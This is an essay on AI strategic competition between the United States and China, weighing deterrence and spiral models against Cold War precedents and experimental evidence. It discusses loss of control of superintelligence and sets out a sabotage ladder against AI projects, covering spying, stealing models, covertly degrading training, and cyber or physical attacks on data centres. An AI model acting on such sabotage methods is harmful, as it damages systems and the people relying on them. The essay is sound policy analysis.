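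Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in an assurance game. One of their examples suggests how much trust mutual restraint would require. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally disastrous, so it goes ahead. It would prefer to hold back only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

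Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide that assurance because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe say almost the opposite about AI in general. Katzke and Futerman's claim fits a secret government compound better than today's American industry, where companies sell access to the frontier models they develop.

### Why trust in the present leader is not enough

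Even if the United States could prove that its present leaders meant China no harm, China might still attack. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) helps explain why. Fearon asked why rational governments fight when some division of what they dispute would normally leave both better off than a costly war. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot bind itself to respect today's division later, so a declining one may fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. It may do so even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

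Suppose, for example, that a leader and a rival are dividing something worth 100 now and 400 over all the years to come (the numbers are invented). If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning the whole 500, and each loses 20 in the war whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 230 to each (0.5 × 500 − 20). A lasting even split would give each 250, so both prefer it to war.

But suppose the leader's AI will cut the rival's chance of winning to 0.1 by the later period. A war would then be worth only 20 to the rival (0.1 × 400 − 20), and the leader could make the rival settle for about that much. Even if the leader gave up the whole 100 today, the rival could expect only 120 by waiting. Fighting now is worth 230, so the rival attacks.

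The leader in this example has no plans for conquest. It merely takes what its bargaining position allows. The rival might still hope that the leader would keep to an even split out of goodwill. If it thinks this will happen with probability m, waiting is worth 50 + 200m + 20(1 − m), so it will wait only if

50 + 200m + 20(1 − m) > 230

which requires m to be above 0.89. Suppose the rival trusts the present American government completely but expects five more governments to hold office while the advantage lasts. If it gives each of them an independent 95 percent chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all five will keep it is 77 percent. This exaggerates the danger somewhat, because a promise that the fifth government breaks does less harm than one that the first breaks. But no further evidence about the present government could raise the figure, because the rival is already certain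 about that government.

A smaller shift in power would make peace easier to keep. If the rival's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, a later war would be worth 140 to it, and the leader could keep the peace by conceding slightly more than 90 of the 100 at stake today. That is a large concession, but the leader would still do better than by fighting. A modest lead may therefore allow a peaceful settlement that a commanding lead rules out. China's nuclear weapons, if they remain usable, would also limit the shift in power.

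The leader could also try to remain vulnerable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers whether the United States might reassure China by leaving its AI facilities open to attack. He points out that this works only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to punish bad behaviour. The American AI industry is large and mostly privately owned, with many duplicate facilities, so making it vulnerable enough would be hard physically and politically. Mueller has more hope for benefits that continue only as long as both sides behave well. These give the leader a continuing reason to keep its word, whereas a one-time benefit leaves it free to change its mind afterwards.

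Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise that it won't use AGI to dominate others. This commitment problem might make a rival prefer war to waiting, but a preventive attack on AI would also have to work, and at an acceptable risk.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rivals could attack an AI project fairly easily, and hope to base a stable peace on this. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI when they wrote. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that no state can expect to win a monopoly of superintelligence, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM,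 by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers in the Cold War.

Their argument begins with the rival's survival. If the leader loses control of a superintelligence, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, the rival is at its mercy. The rival therefore has reason to act before the project is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues set out its options as a ladder of increasingly hostile measures:

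- spying on the developer's messages, devices and facilities;
- stealing models, secretly degrading their training, or making chips fail more often;
- openly using cyberattacks to disable data centres or the power plants that supply them;
- physically attacking data centres or power plants;
- attacking many data centres at once, or threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think the lower rungs would usually be enough. Training a large model is unpredictable even without sabotage, so a developer might not realise that sabotage was why a model had turned out badly. They consider an effective defence almost impossible. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even then, hackers and disloyal employees could get in.

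Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to preserve this vulnerability. They suggest an understanding that nobody will fortify large data centres, like the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Governments would also explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and put data centres far from cities. Inspections would help them avoid attacking ordinary commercial services by mistake.

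MAIM's account of motives comes from the spiral model, since the rival acts from fear and need not be expansionist. Its expectation that a firm threat will produce restraint comes from the deterrence model, but with the roles reversed, since the state that is behind threatens the one that is ahead. These two parts are hard to reconcile, because the threat would restrain American leaders only if they saw Chinese sabotage as a defensive response to their own ambitions. The spiral model predicts that they would see it as aggression, much as Acheson saw China's intervention in Korea, and would want superintelligence even more.

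Announcing the rules beforehand might prevent that misunderstanding after an open attack. It would help less after secret sabotage, which works best when the victim doesn't recognise it. Such sabotage might still stop a particular project, but a government that blamed the failure on bad luck would try again.

Sabotage must also be very reliable to deter a project if the prize is large. If a project costs 20 and success is worth 100, a government should go ahead unless it expects sabotage to succeed at least 80 percent of the time. If success is worth 1,000, that threshold rises to 98 percent. The more decisive superintelligence looks, the more eager a rival will be to stop it, but the harder it will be to discourage the leader from trying to build it.

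*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, raises more practical objections to MAIM. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat to do so is not credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and governments would have no obvious threshold for attacking. These objections are strongest against MAIM as a stable system, but they do not rule out a single desperate attack or a long campaign of cyberattacks that slowed the leader without stopping it.

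### Would a government risk an attack?

Mueller distinguishes wanting to attack from deciding to attack. An AI race might frighten leaders badly, but before attacking they would still have to conclude that an attack was better than the alternatives. Governments usually conclude that it isn't, which is why wars between states are rare even though hostility is common.

Large attacks on the American or Chinese AI industry look especially unattractive because both countries have nuclear weapons. According to Mueller, a few small strikes with few casualties would not cripple American AI. An attack large enough to do so would risk nuclear retaliation, and much the same is true of China. Cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations are harder to deter, because the victim may not know who was responsible and would be unlikely to respond with nuclear weapons. Threatening equal damage to the attacker's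 AI industry may not work, because a country that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its weaker industry to damage the leader's stronger one. But attacks small enough to hide may also be too small to change the outcome.

Burdette and Demelash examine the conditions that would tempt states to start a preventive war over AGI in a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They think such a war is far less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues do. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical in their post *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Rendall and colleagues cite both works when they say it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. A data centre about to produce superintelligence may look much like one training another commercial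 model, so a government would have to risk nuclear war based on a forecast.

A rival's leaders may not believe forecasts of superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assumes that China will watch American AI closely and that American companies cannot keep its spies out. But it notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. Good intelligence about what American models can do would not settle that disagreement, because the disagreement is about what later models will do.

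Rendall and colleagues answer that governments have accepted a risk of nuclear war before. The United States did so in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it was clear that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. How much risk it would accept depends on how strongly it believes that the rival's lead will be decisive. Suppose Chinese leaders think that American domination would be half as bad as a nuclear war and that an attack has an even chance of preventing it. If b is the probability they give to American domination without an attack, and w the probability that attacking leads to nuclear war, then attacking looks worthwhile when

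b × 0.5 × 0.5 > w

If b is 5 percent, Chinese leaders should attack only if w is below about 1 percent. If b is 90 percent, they should attack even if w is as high as 22 percent. A change in their beliefs about American AI is enough to move them from the first case to the second, even if American AI itself stays the same.

This supports Mueller's point that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its real capabilities. He advises the United States not to exaggerate AGI's military power while it leads in AI. He admits that AI companies, which have a stronger voice than the government on this subject, have a strong incentive to exaggerate that power to attract investors.

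Following his advice too well would also be risky. As Rendall and colleagues observe, officials who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. And they could suddenly change their minds. Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Mueller, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build confidence in each other. He thinks the strategic position in AI could change within weeks or months, giving governments little time to check what they were seeing before they felt pressure to strike first.

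Mueller observes that a state that had developed AGI could also be tempted to use force to stop others from getting it. A rival that foresaw this would have another reason to act early, even if it expected no demands from the leader.

A war over something other than AI could also lead to attacks on a rival's AI industry. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Mueller notes that in such a war either side might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken its economy or armed forces.

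On present evidence, a deliberate large-scale attack to stop an AI project looks unlikely because of nuclear deterrence and doubts about superintelligence, though the doubts are less dependable than the deterrence. Theft and covert sabotage are much more plausible because they take fewer resources and are easier to deny.

### Copying and rushing

China may not want to damage American AI. Mueller suggests that its leaders might keep to a "fast follow" strategy and let the United States reach AGI first. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case, China would prioritize espionage, and an attack could be counterproductive because it would interrupt the work China hoped to copy.

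China might abandon that restraint if the United States stopped it from copying American technology. Better security would help the United States keep its lead, but it would leave China with less to lose from sabotage. China could also develop more of its own technology, an option that Katzke and Futerman leave out when they present a choice between theft and attack. Still, the measures that would make the American lead commanding would also do the most to end China's stake in American progress.

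A rival that decides to race might also take more risks with its own AI. Brundage argued in 2025 that competition was already having this effect on companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their published safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside experts often had only days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage thinks better testing methods explain only part of this change, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

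A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies this reasoning to governments. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. On this view, a rival that is behind does best to launch an unfinished system before the leader can launch its own. Threats of destruction cannot prevent this, because each government already accepts that risk by racing.

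The argument assumes that the follower could overtake the leader by being reckless. That is believable when the follower is a few months behind, but much less so when it is years behind. As the lead grows, the follower therefore has less reason to be reckless and more reason to turn to sabotage. The reduced incentive for recklessness is a point in favour of a larger lead, provided that the United States can survive the period when it is building one.

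Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest preparing for that period without trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. China could do the same. If each country expected to withstand the other's lead, both would have less reason to attack. Mueller had already noted that most measures to protect AI facilities do little to threaten anyone else.

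MAIM depends on each side's data centres remaining easy to disable. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, Chinese leaders would see a programme to protect American data centres as preparation for a bid for superintelligence, and might attack before it was finished, whereas if Mueller is right, the programme would make an attack look pointless. Much depends on whether the protection only keeps American AI running after an attack or also lets the United States pursue a monopoly safely, and Chinese leaders might find it hard to tell which.

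## What do earlier leads in weapons show?

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States was the only country that could make atomic bombs. This is the closest precedent for a commanding lead in AI, and the Soviet response doesn't fit either model neatly. Soviet leaders avoided war with the United States, but they also resisted its demands and hurried to build their own bomb.

### The Soviet bomb

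The Soviet Union began a small atomic programme in 1943, while it was still an American ally and its spies were reporting on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb project. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee to run a far larger programme under Lavrenty Beria, the head of his secret police. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway cites a recollection that Stalin told the programme's leaders that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence analysts had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, whose design spies had supplied.

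This looks like the counter-arming that the spiral model predicts, but an expansionist Soviet Union would also have wanted the bomb. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, accepts that the United States could have done more to calm Soviet fears of its monopoly, but cannot imagine any reasonable effort that would have persuaded the Soviet Union to do without nuclear weapons. Stalin treated rivals at home as mortal threats and had them killed, and Communist doctrine taught that capitalist states were bound to be hostile. He was never going to feel safe while only capitalists knew how to build the bomb. The Soviet programme also began before the monopoly, so the American lead probably affected its speed more than its existence.

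The main American attempt at reassurance, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the order of steps. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Each government was asking the other to trust it when trust was most dangerous. Aschenbrenner's plan for AI has the same difficulty, since the United States would offer China a bargain only once the United States was clearly going to win.

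### Stalin's reading of American strength

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the atomic bomb would make Soviet negotiators more accommodating at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing important. Soviet documents help to explain why. According to Jervis, Stalin told Molotov that they would get nothing serious from the Americans and British "if we begin to give in to intimidation or betray uncertainty". The historian Vladimir Pechatnov, summarising the two men's letters from that autumn, says Stalin thought the "Anglo-Saxons" were hostile at heart and understood only firmness.

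Stalin therefore expected the Americans to act much like the expansionist rival in the deterrence model, treating a concession as weakness and demanding more. If both governments believe this about each other, a lead makes the weaker one more stubborn, because it thinks it has more weakness to hide. Holloway similarly thinks the bomb probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force, for fear of war, but less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak.

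It is harder to tell how much Stalin also feared an American attack. Jervis warns that official Soviet analyses of the Western threat are often vague and ambiguous. Anatoly Dobrynin, later the Soviet ambassador in Washington, claimed that by the early 1950s Stalin believed the Americans were preparing for all-out war. But Jervis thinks this fear produced more restraint than belligerence, whereas in a full security dilemma the Soviet Union would have responded with arms and hostility. This seems right about Soviet diplomacy in dangerous moments, but it understates how much the Soviet Union armed. A government can avoid provoking a stronger opponent because it is building the weapons that will make it less vulnerable.

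Stalin also had reasons for hostility that no American policy could have removed. He needed foreign enemies to justify repression and his absolute power, and he knew that contact with the West would undermine people's faith in Communism. A rival like this doesn't fit the spiral model, because reassurance would also threaten its government.

### Berlin and Korea

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Stalin wanted to stop the United States, Britain and France from turning their own zones into a West German state or, failing that, to push them out of the city. He did this while only the United States had atomic bombs, so the monopoly did not prevent every challenge.

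The American atomic monopoly may have influenced the kind of challenge Stalin chose. Blockading West Berlin put pressure on the Western powers without requiring Soviet troops to attack anyone. When the West supplied the city by air, Soviet forces harassed some of the flights but didn't shoot the transport planes down. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of a West German state.

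The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found from declassified records that the United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and that none of the 50 was assembled. During the crisis Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. A state can lead in a new technology for years before it turns that lead into usable military force, which supports Bauschard's complaint that advocates of an AI lead skip this step.

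The bomb also does little to explain why the Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe. Jervis notes that researchers have yet to find any serious plan for an invasion in the Soviet archives, and that before the Korean War American officials did not really expect one. They feared that Communists would come to power in ruined countries through elections, subversion and unrest, and atomic bombs were little use against any of these.

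Jervis finds that Stalin held back mainly where he expected a strong Western response. He was willing to take opportunities in northern Iran, Turkey and Korea. According to Soviet documents, he authorised North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb by then, but the United States still had far more atomic bombs. In the deterrence inequality, C was enormous, but Stalin thought p was close to zero. The case is good evidence for the deterrence model's emphasis on credibility, but not for the belief that a technological lead is enough to make a threat credible. If Chinese leaders doubted that the United States would fight over Taiwan, better American AI would not necessarily change their minds.

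### The temptation to use a lead before it ends

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly to stop other countries from building atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity of any unfriendly country to make atomic weapons once that country started making them. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech, and a week later the air force suspended the commandant of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for advocating something similar. Truman's advisers had already rejected preventive war that spring in NSC-68, a secret strategy paper. They thought Americans would find it repugnant, and doubted that the available bombs could force the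 Soviet Union to surrender.

According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, American officials worried most about their shrinking advantage after 1949, when the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly but was still far ahead. This fits Fearon's point about declining states. An American government that saw its AI lead disappearing might be tempted to launch a preventive attack, though writers who expect such an attack usually imagine it coming from China.

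Truman's refusal is encouraging, although he had practical reasons as well as moral ones. Even so, American good intentions might not have reassured Moscow, because Soviet leaders in 1945 could not know that people who thought like Groves would lose the argument, or keep losing it under later presidents.

Atomic bombs had only military and political uses, whereas AI also has civilian ones, so China's persistence in developing AI is weaker evidence of fear than Stalin's pursuit of the bomb was. China also has less cause for alarm than Stalin had in 1945. He had no nuclear weapons and faced an opponent that had just destroyed two cities with them, while China has a nuclear arsenal and AI models that trail the American ones by months.

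### Was the Cold War a security dilemma?

Writing ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed, Jervis argues that the Cold War contained elements of a security dilemma but that its root "at best was a clash of social systems". He first sets out what the archives should show if the security dilemma explained the conflict. Both governments would have been preoccupied with defending themselves and would have welcomed measures to stabilise the existing situation. They might still have had real disagreements, but the main obstacle to settling them would have been each side's fear that the other would exploit it. Much of the conflict would have disappeared if each had been able to read the other's files.

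The Soviet side fails this test because its leaders, though unwilling to risk what they already had, wanted and expected more. At their summit in Vienna in 1961, Nikita Khrushchev told John F. Kennedy that Communism would triumph through the will of the peoples and the laws of history, and that the Soviet Union was not imposing it on anyone. Kennedy replied that small groups allied with Moscow were seizing power in countries friendly to the United States. The two men understood each other well enough, but Khrushchev believed that promising to respect the status quo would mean agreeing to hold back history.

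The United States comes closer to being a security seeker. It had most of what it wanted in 1945 and would gladly have kept the world as it was. But its leaders thought the world was too unstable to stay that way, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. Jervis says fear drove the United States to seek gains. To Soviet leaders, such a policy would have looked much like expansion.

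He calls this a "deep" security dilemma. An ordinary security dilemma comes from mistrust, and better understanding could solve it. In a deep one, both states might be willing to give up expansion in return for safety, but they can't both be safe because of something else, such as technology, a shift in power, or what each side thinks it needs to feel secure. If each of two states feels safe only with a larger army than the other, no agreement can satisfy both. Making concessions to such a state would be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor, even though its motives are defensive.

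This is a more troubling precedent for AI than the ordinary spiral. If the American and Chinese governments each feel safe only with a commanding lead, they cannot both feel safe, even if each learns that the other is only afraid.

Jervis thinks the arms competition fits the security dilemma better than the Cold War as a whole does, at least after the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union became able to retaliate after an American first strike. Each government tended to believe that the other wanted superiority for political leverage. The evidence suggests that "nightmares of inferiority" drove both, reinforced by the political influence of their armed forces. Soviet leaders never seriously contemplated an unprovoked attack in Europe after 1950, but they kept a larger army there than they needed and organised it for one. NATO governments had to assume the worst, so the United States developed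 larger nuclear forces and more ways of using them. Jervis argues that a defensive posture would have served Soviet interests better, as Mikhail Gorbachev eventually realised.

According to Jervis, neither side could be secure until both governments stopped seeking superiority and settled for arrangements that kept the other from gaining it. Advocates of a commanding AI lead expect superiority to come first and to produce such arrangements.

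The diagnosis can also depend on how far back one traces a state's motives. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Khrushchev seems at first glance to have wanted only to protect Cuba and his own country. Later research suggested that he also wanted the missiles to press the United States over West Berlin, which makes his motive offensive. But he probably wanted to do that to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which makes it defensive again. An observer of Chinese AI policy could easily stop tracing motives at whatever point fit what they already believed.

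Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, applies the security dilemma much more widely, arguing that great powers are always subject to it and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. If so, the size of the American lead would make little difference to whether China competes. The claim is plausible for the United States and the Soviet Union, but it can't be extended beyond great powers, since Japan and West Germany lived under American superiority without trying to end it.

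### The cases on which the models were built

The Anglo-German naval race is the standard example of a spiral, but it began with a deliberate challenge. From 1898, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz persuaded the German parliament to pay for a battle fleet large enough that Britain would not dare to fight it, because even a victorious British navy would be too damaged to face France and Russia. Tirpitz hoped the fleet would make Britain more respectful of German ambitions overseas. Instead, Britain built faster and settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. German leaders saw these agreements as encirclement.

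Britain won its naval race with Germany. By 1914 it had about 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, and in 1913 Tirpitz had in effect accepted a ratio of sixteen British battleships to ten German ones. This is probably the best historical example of a leader outbuilding a rival until the rival stopped trying to catch up. Germany stopped largely because it needed the money for its army, which faced France and Russia on land. China has no comparable reason to give up on AI, because AI may be useful to every part of its armed forces. Losing the naval race also did not stop Germany from going to war in 1914 over a crisis in the Balkans.

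British officials disagreed about what Germany wanted. In a memorandum of January 1907, Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office argued that Germany was either seeking supremacy or drifting without a plan, and that Britain should be firm in either case. Thomas Sanderson, a retired colleague, thought Crowe was unfair to Germany, which he saw as a young power looking for outlets. He added that to foreigners the British Empire must look like a giant sprawled across the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without making it scream. Jervis wrote in 1988 that we still cannot be sure whether British policy was based on a correct reading of German intentions.

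Many historians now doubt that Wilhelmine Germany was a security seeker. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that its leaders had wanted to dominate Europe and had knowingly risked a general war to do it. His evidence included a programme of annexations and economic control that the chancellor's office drew up in September 1914. Critics replied that aims written down after the war had started do not prove why it started. Jervis notes that many Germans believed their country had to become a world power or decline. People who believe this cannot feel secure unless their country expands, so it is hard to classify them as either security seekers or expansionists. These doubts somewhat weaken the spiral model's best example, but Germany may still have wanted war because it felt insecure, as Glaser points out.

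The 1930s support the deterrence model better, but they do not show that superior strength restrains an aggressor. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France had the stronger army and did not use it. In the summer of 1939 Hitler still doubted whether Britain would fight. Jervis thinks that only war would have stopped him, so the most a British government that understood him could have done was fight earlier, when it could have won relatively quickly.

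People in the 1930s greatly overestimated what bombers could do to cities, which made Germany's air force more intimidating than its actual strength justified. So an exaggerated lead in an untested technology can restrain a security seeker and help an aggressor. Mueller's advice not to overstate the military power of AI applies to the follower's claims as much as to the leader's.

### Do arms races lead to war?

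Because the famous cases are contested, political scientists have tried to count all the cases they can find. Michael Wallace began the modern debate in 1979 with a study of 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. He checked whether the two states in each dispute had been in an arms race beforehand and whether the dispute became a war. Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with different definitions and got a very different result.

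| Study | After an arms race | Without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes became wars (82%) | 3 of 71 became wars (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 became wars (25%) | 10 of 74 became wars (14%) |

Diehl objected mainly to how Wallace counted wars. Wallace split each large war into pairs of states, so the two world wars supplied many of his 26 cases, even though the pairs had not gone to war independently. Diehl combined these pairs. He also objected to Wallace's index of arms races, which multiplied the two states' rates of growth, so a very fast build-up by one state could count as a race even if the other was hardly arming. Diehl required both to raise military spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years. In his data, the remaining difference is small enough that chance alone would produce one at least as large about a quarter of the time.

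Later work supported part of Wallace's claim. Susan Sample re-ran the tests in the late 1990s and found that mutual build-ups did make disputes between major powers more likely to escalate before the Second World War. She did not find this effect after the war, and thought nuclear weapons were the likely reason. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison found that, among pairs of states that already regarded each other as rivals, those in arms races were more likely to have disputes and more likely to go to war. Studying rivals helps to answer the objection that arms races and wars go together only because hostile states have more of both.

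This is only a partial answer, since the most hostile rivals may be the ones that race. An expansionist state that armed and then attacked would produce the same numbers as a spiral. In 1982 Wallace tried to separate the two explanations by testing whether disputes escalated less when the state defending the status quo was stronger, as the maxim "if you want peace, prepare for war" implies. He found little support for this, and races again predicted escalation. But he used the same data that Diehl criticised.

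The studies are only loosely relevant to AI. They measure military spending, whereas most spending on AI is commercial, so nobody could sensibly apply Diehl's 8 percent rule to it. Sample's finding carries over best, because it agrees with the theoretical reasons to think that an AI race between two nuclear powers would probably not end in a deliberate war.

### Does superiority win crises?

If the deterrence model is right about strength, states with more nuclear weapons should achieve their goals in crises more often. Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that they do. He studied 20 crises between nuclear powers from 1945 to 2001, which involved 26 pairs of opponents. The state with more warheads achieved its basic goals in 14 pairs (54 percent), and the state with fewer did so in 4 (15 percent). In the other 8, neither did. Kroenig argues that the state with more warheads would suffer less in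 a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a higher risk of one, and its opponent backs down sooner.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann published a contrary result in the same year. They examined 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and states without them about 32 percent. Nuclear superiority did not help either. They argue that a threat to use nuclear weapons over anything less than survival is hard to believe, because carrying it out would do the threatening state too much harm.

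The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Kroenig counts a state as winning if it got what it wanted, which may simply be for the other side to stop. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for a change, which are harder to enforce. Both results could be true if superiority helps a state defend what it has but does little to help it win concessions. Kroenig's sample is also very small. In many of his pairs, the superior state was the United States, which had a larger economy, more allies and a stronger navy as well as more warheads, so those other advantages may explain the results he attributes to nuclear weapons.

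This is a reason to doubt that a lead in AI would let the United States dictate terms, and a weaker reason to expect it to help in a defensive crisis. Neither study addresses whether superiority persuades a rival to stop building weapons.

A survey experiment that Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston ran in China in 2015, summarised on HKU's *Faculty members* page, gives more direct evidence on how China might respond to American pressure. It tested how people would judge a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose above its baseline if the leader cited the cost of conflict to China's development, appealed to the country's peaceful identity, accepted mediation by the United Nations, or promised economic sanctions instead of force. It fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks, if the leader gave way to American military threats. Such threats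 therefore made the same concession harder to justify at home. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so this matters only if they care about public opinion, as Quek and Johnston acknowledge.

### How people judge a rival's intentions

The models also make claims about what people believe, which experiments can test more directly than historical cases can. In 2024 Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published parallel survey experiments with the Chinese and American publics to test whether people see their own country's actions as defensive without realising how those actions look to the other side. Kertzer reports in *Research* that they found this pattern in both countries, and that it was especially pronounced among the Chinese.

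They also tested the usual remedy, asking people to consider the other side's point of view. This changed which policies people preferred, but often made them favour escalation. The likely reason, according to HKU, is that taking a rival's perspective can backfire when people feel that the rival threatens their identity or goals. Someone who thinks seriously about how China sees American chip controls may become more sympathetic, or may conclude that China has strong reasons to retaliate. The experiment is a fairly strong reason to have less hope that empathy will interrupt spirals, a hope that Jervis's early work encouraged.

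Other remedies did no better. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, describe surveys that they ran in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about four things that should, in theory, make a rival look less threatening:

- whether offensive and defensive weapons are easy to tell apart;
- economic interdependence;
- nuclear weapons;
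- the fact that the other side faces the same dilemma.

None of them readily reduced the sense of threat, which suggests that speeches about shared interests will do little to calm either public about AI. The underlying conditions may still matter, because reminding someone of a condition has a much weaker effect than living under it for years.

The people who decide how to respond to an AI lead may resemble the general public. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists overstate the differences between them. Advisers may not correct a leader's errors. In a large experiment by Kertzer, Carly Wayne and others, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less in response to new information. A government that starts out convinced of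 its rival's resolve might therefore respond very little to a costly signal of restraint.

Strength may also affect the judgement of the people who have it. Pomeroy, in *The Damocles Delusion*, finds that a sense of their state's power makes people rely more on gut feelings and prior beliefs, and so perceive more threats. This would help to explain why Americans can be well ahead in AI and still feel that they are losing. Brian Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer report that people also tend to favour the deterrence model when they think intuitively, and diplomacy when they think carefully. Their evidence includes an experiment that put people under time pressure and a large analysis of texts by American Cold War officials. Together, the two findings imply that the leading state is the most likely to assume that firmness works, but they do not show whether that assumption is wrong in a particular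 case.

In three laboratory experiments by Quek, players with strong resolve were more likely to pay to show it, but their opponents did not back down as those players expected. Another of his experiments supports Fearon's account of war. Conflict rose sharply when power was going to shift and players could not make binding promises, while hiding information from them made no significant difference. If this holds for governments, rivals' fear of what the leading state could do later may be more dangerous than their uncertainty about its current abilities.

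The best evidence on real leaders comes from Keren Yarhi-Milo's 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary*, which draws on some 30,000 archival documents. She studied how the British judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Intelligence services based their estimates of intentions mainly on the adversary's military forces, which they were good at counting. Political leaders paid more attention to vivid information, particularly their own impressions from meetings, and interpreted it according to their existing beliefs. Ronald Reagan came to trust Gorbachev largely through their personal dealings, while American intelligence agencies, still watching Soviet missiles, remained more sceptical. Neville Chamberlain's meetings with Hitler show that such impressions can be badly wrong.

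Neither group behaved quite as the signalling models assume. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found in an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament that leaders can notice costly signals, but how credible the members found a signal depended on their general views of foreign policy. For AI, intelligence agencies will probably concentrate on chips and data centres, because those are the parts of a lead they can count. A US president who meets Xi Jinping may set the agencies' estimates aside, and Xi may do the same with his own agencies' reports on the United States.

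## What evidence would tell the two models apart?

A rival may arm because it is frightened or because it wants to expand, so we learn little about China's motives just from seeing it build chips, models and missiles. If a rival doesn't arm in response, that also proves little, because it may be content, deterred, or short of chips and engineers.

When Jervis asked whether the Cold War was a security dilemma, he concluded that behaviour alone rarely settles the question, since the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. If it did, governments would presumably recognise security dilemmas when they were in them. Both explanations can also be partly right. In *Racing toward Tragedy?*, Liff and Ikenberry attribute military competition in Asia both to security dilemmas and to specific conflicts of interest, such as territorial disputes.

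But the two models differ on when a rival arms, what it buys, and how it reacts when the leader or the balance of power changes.

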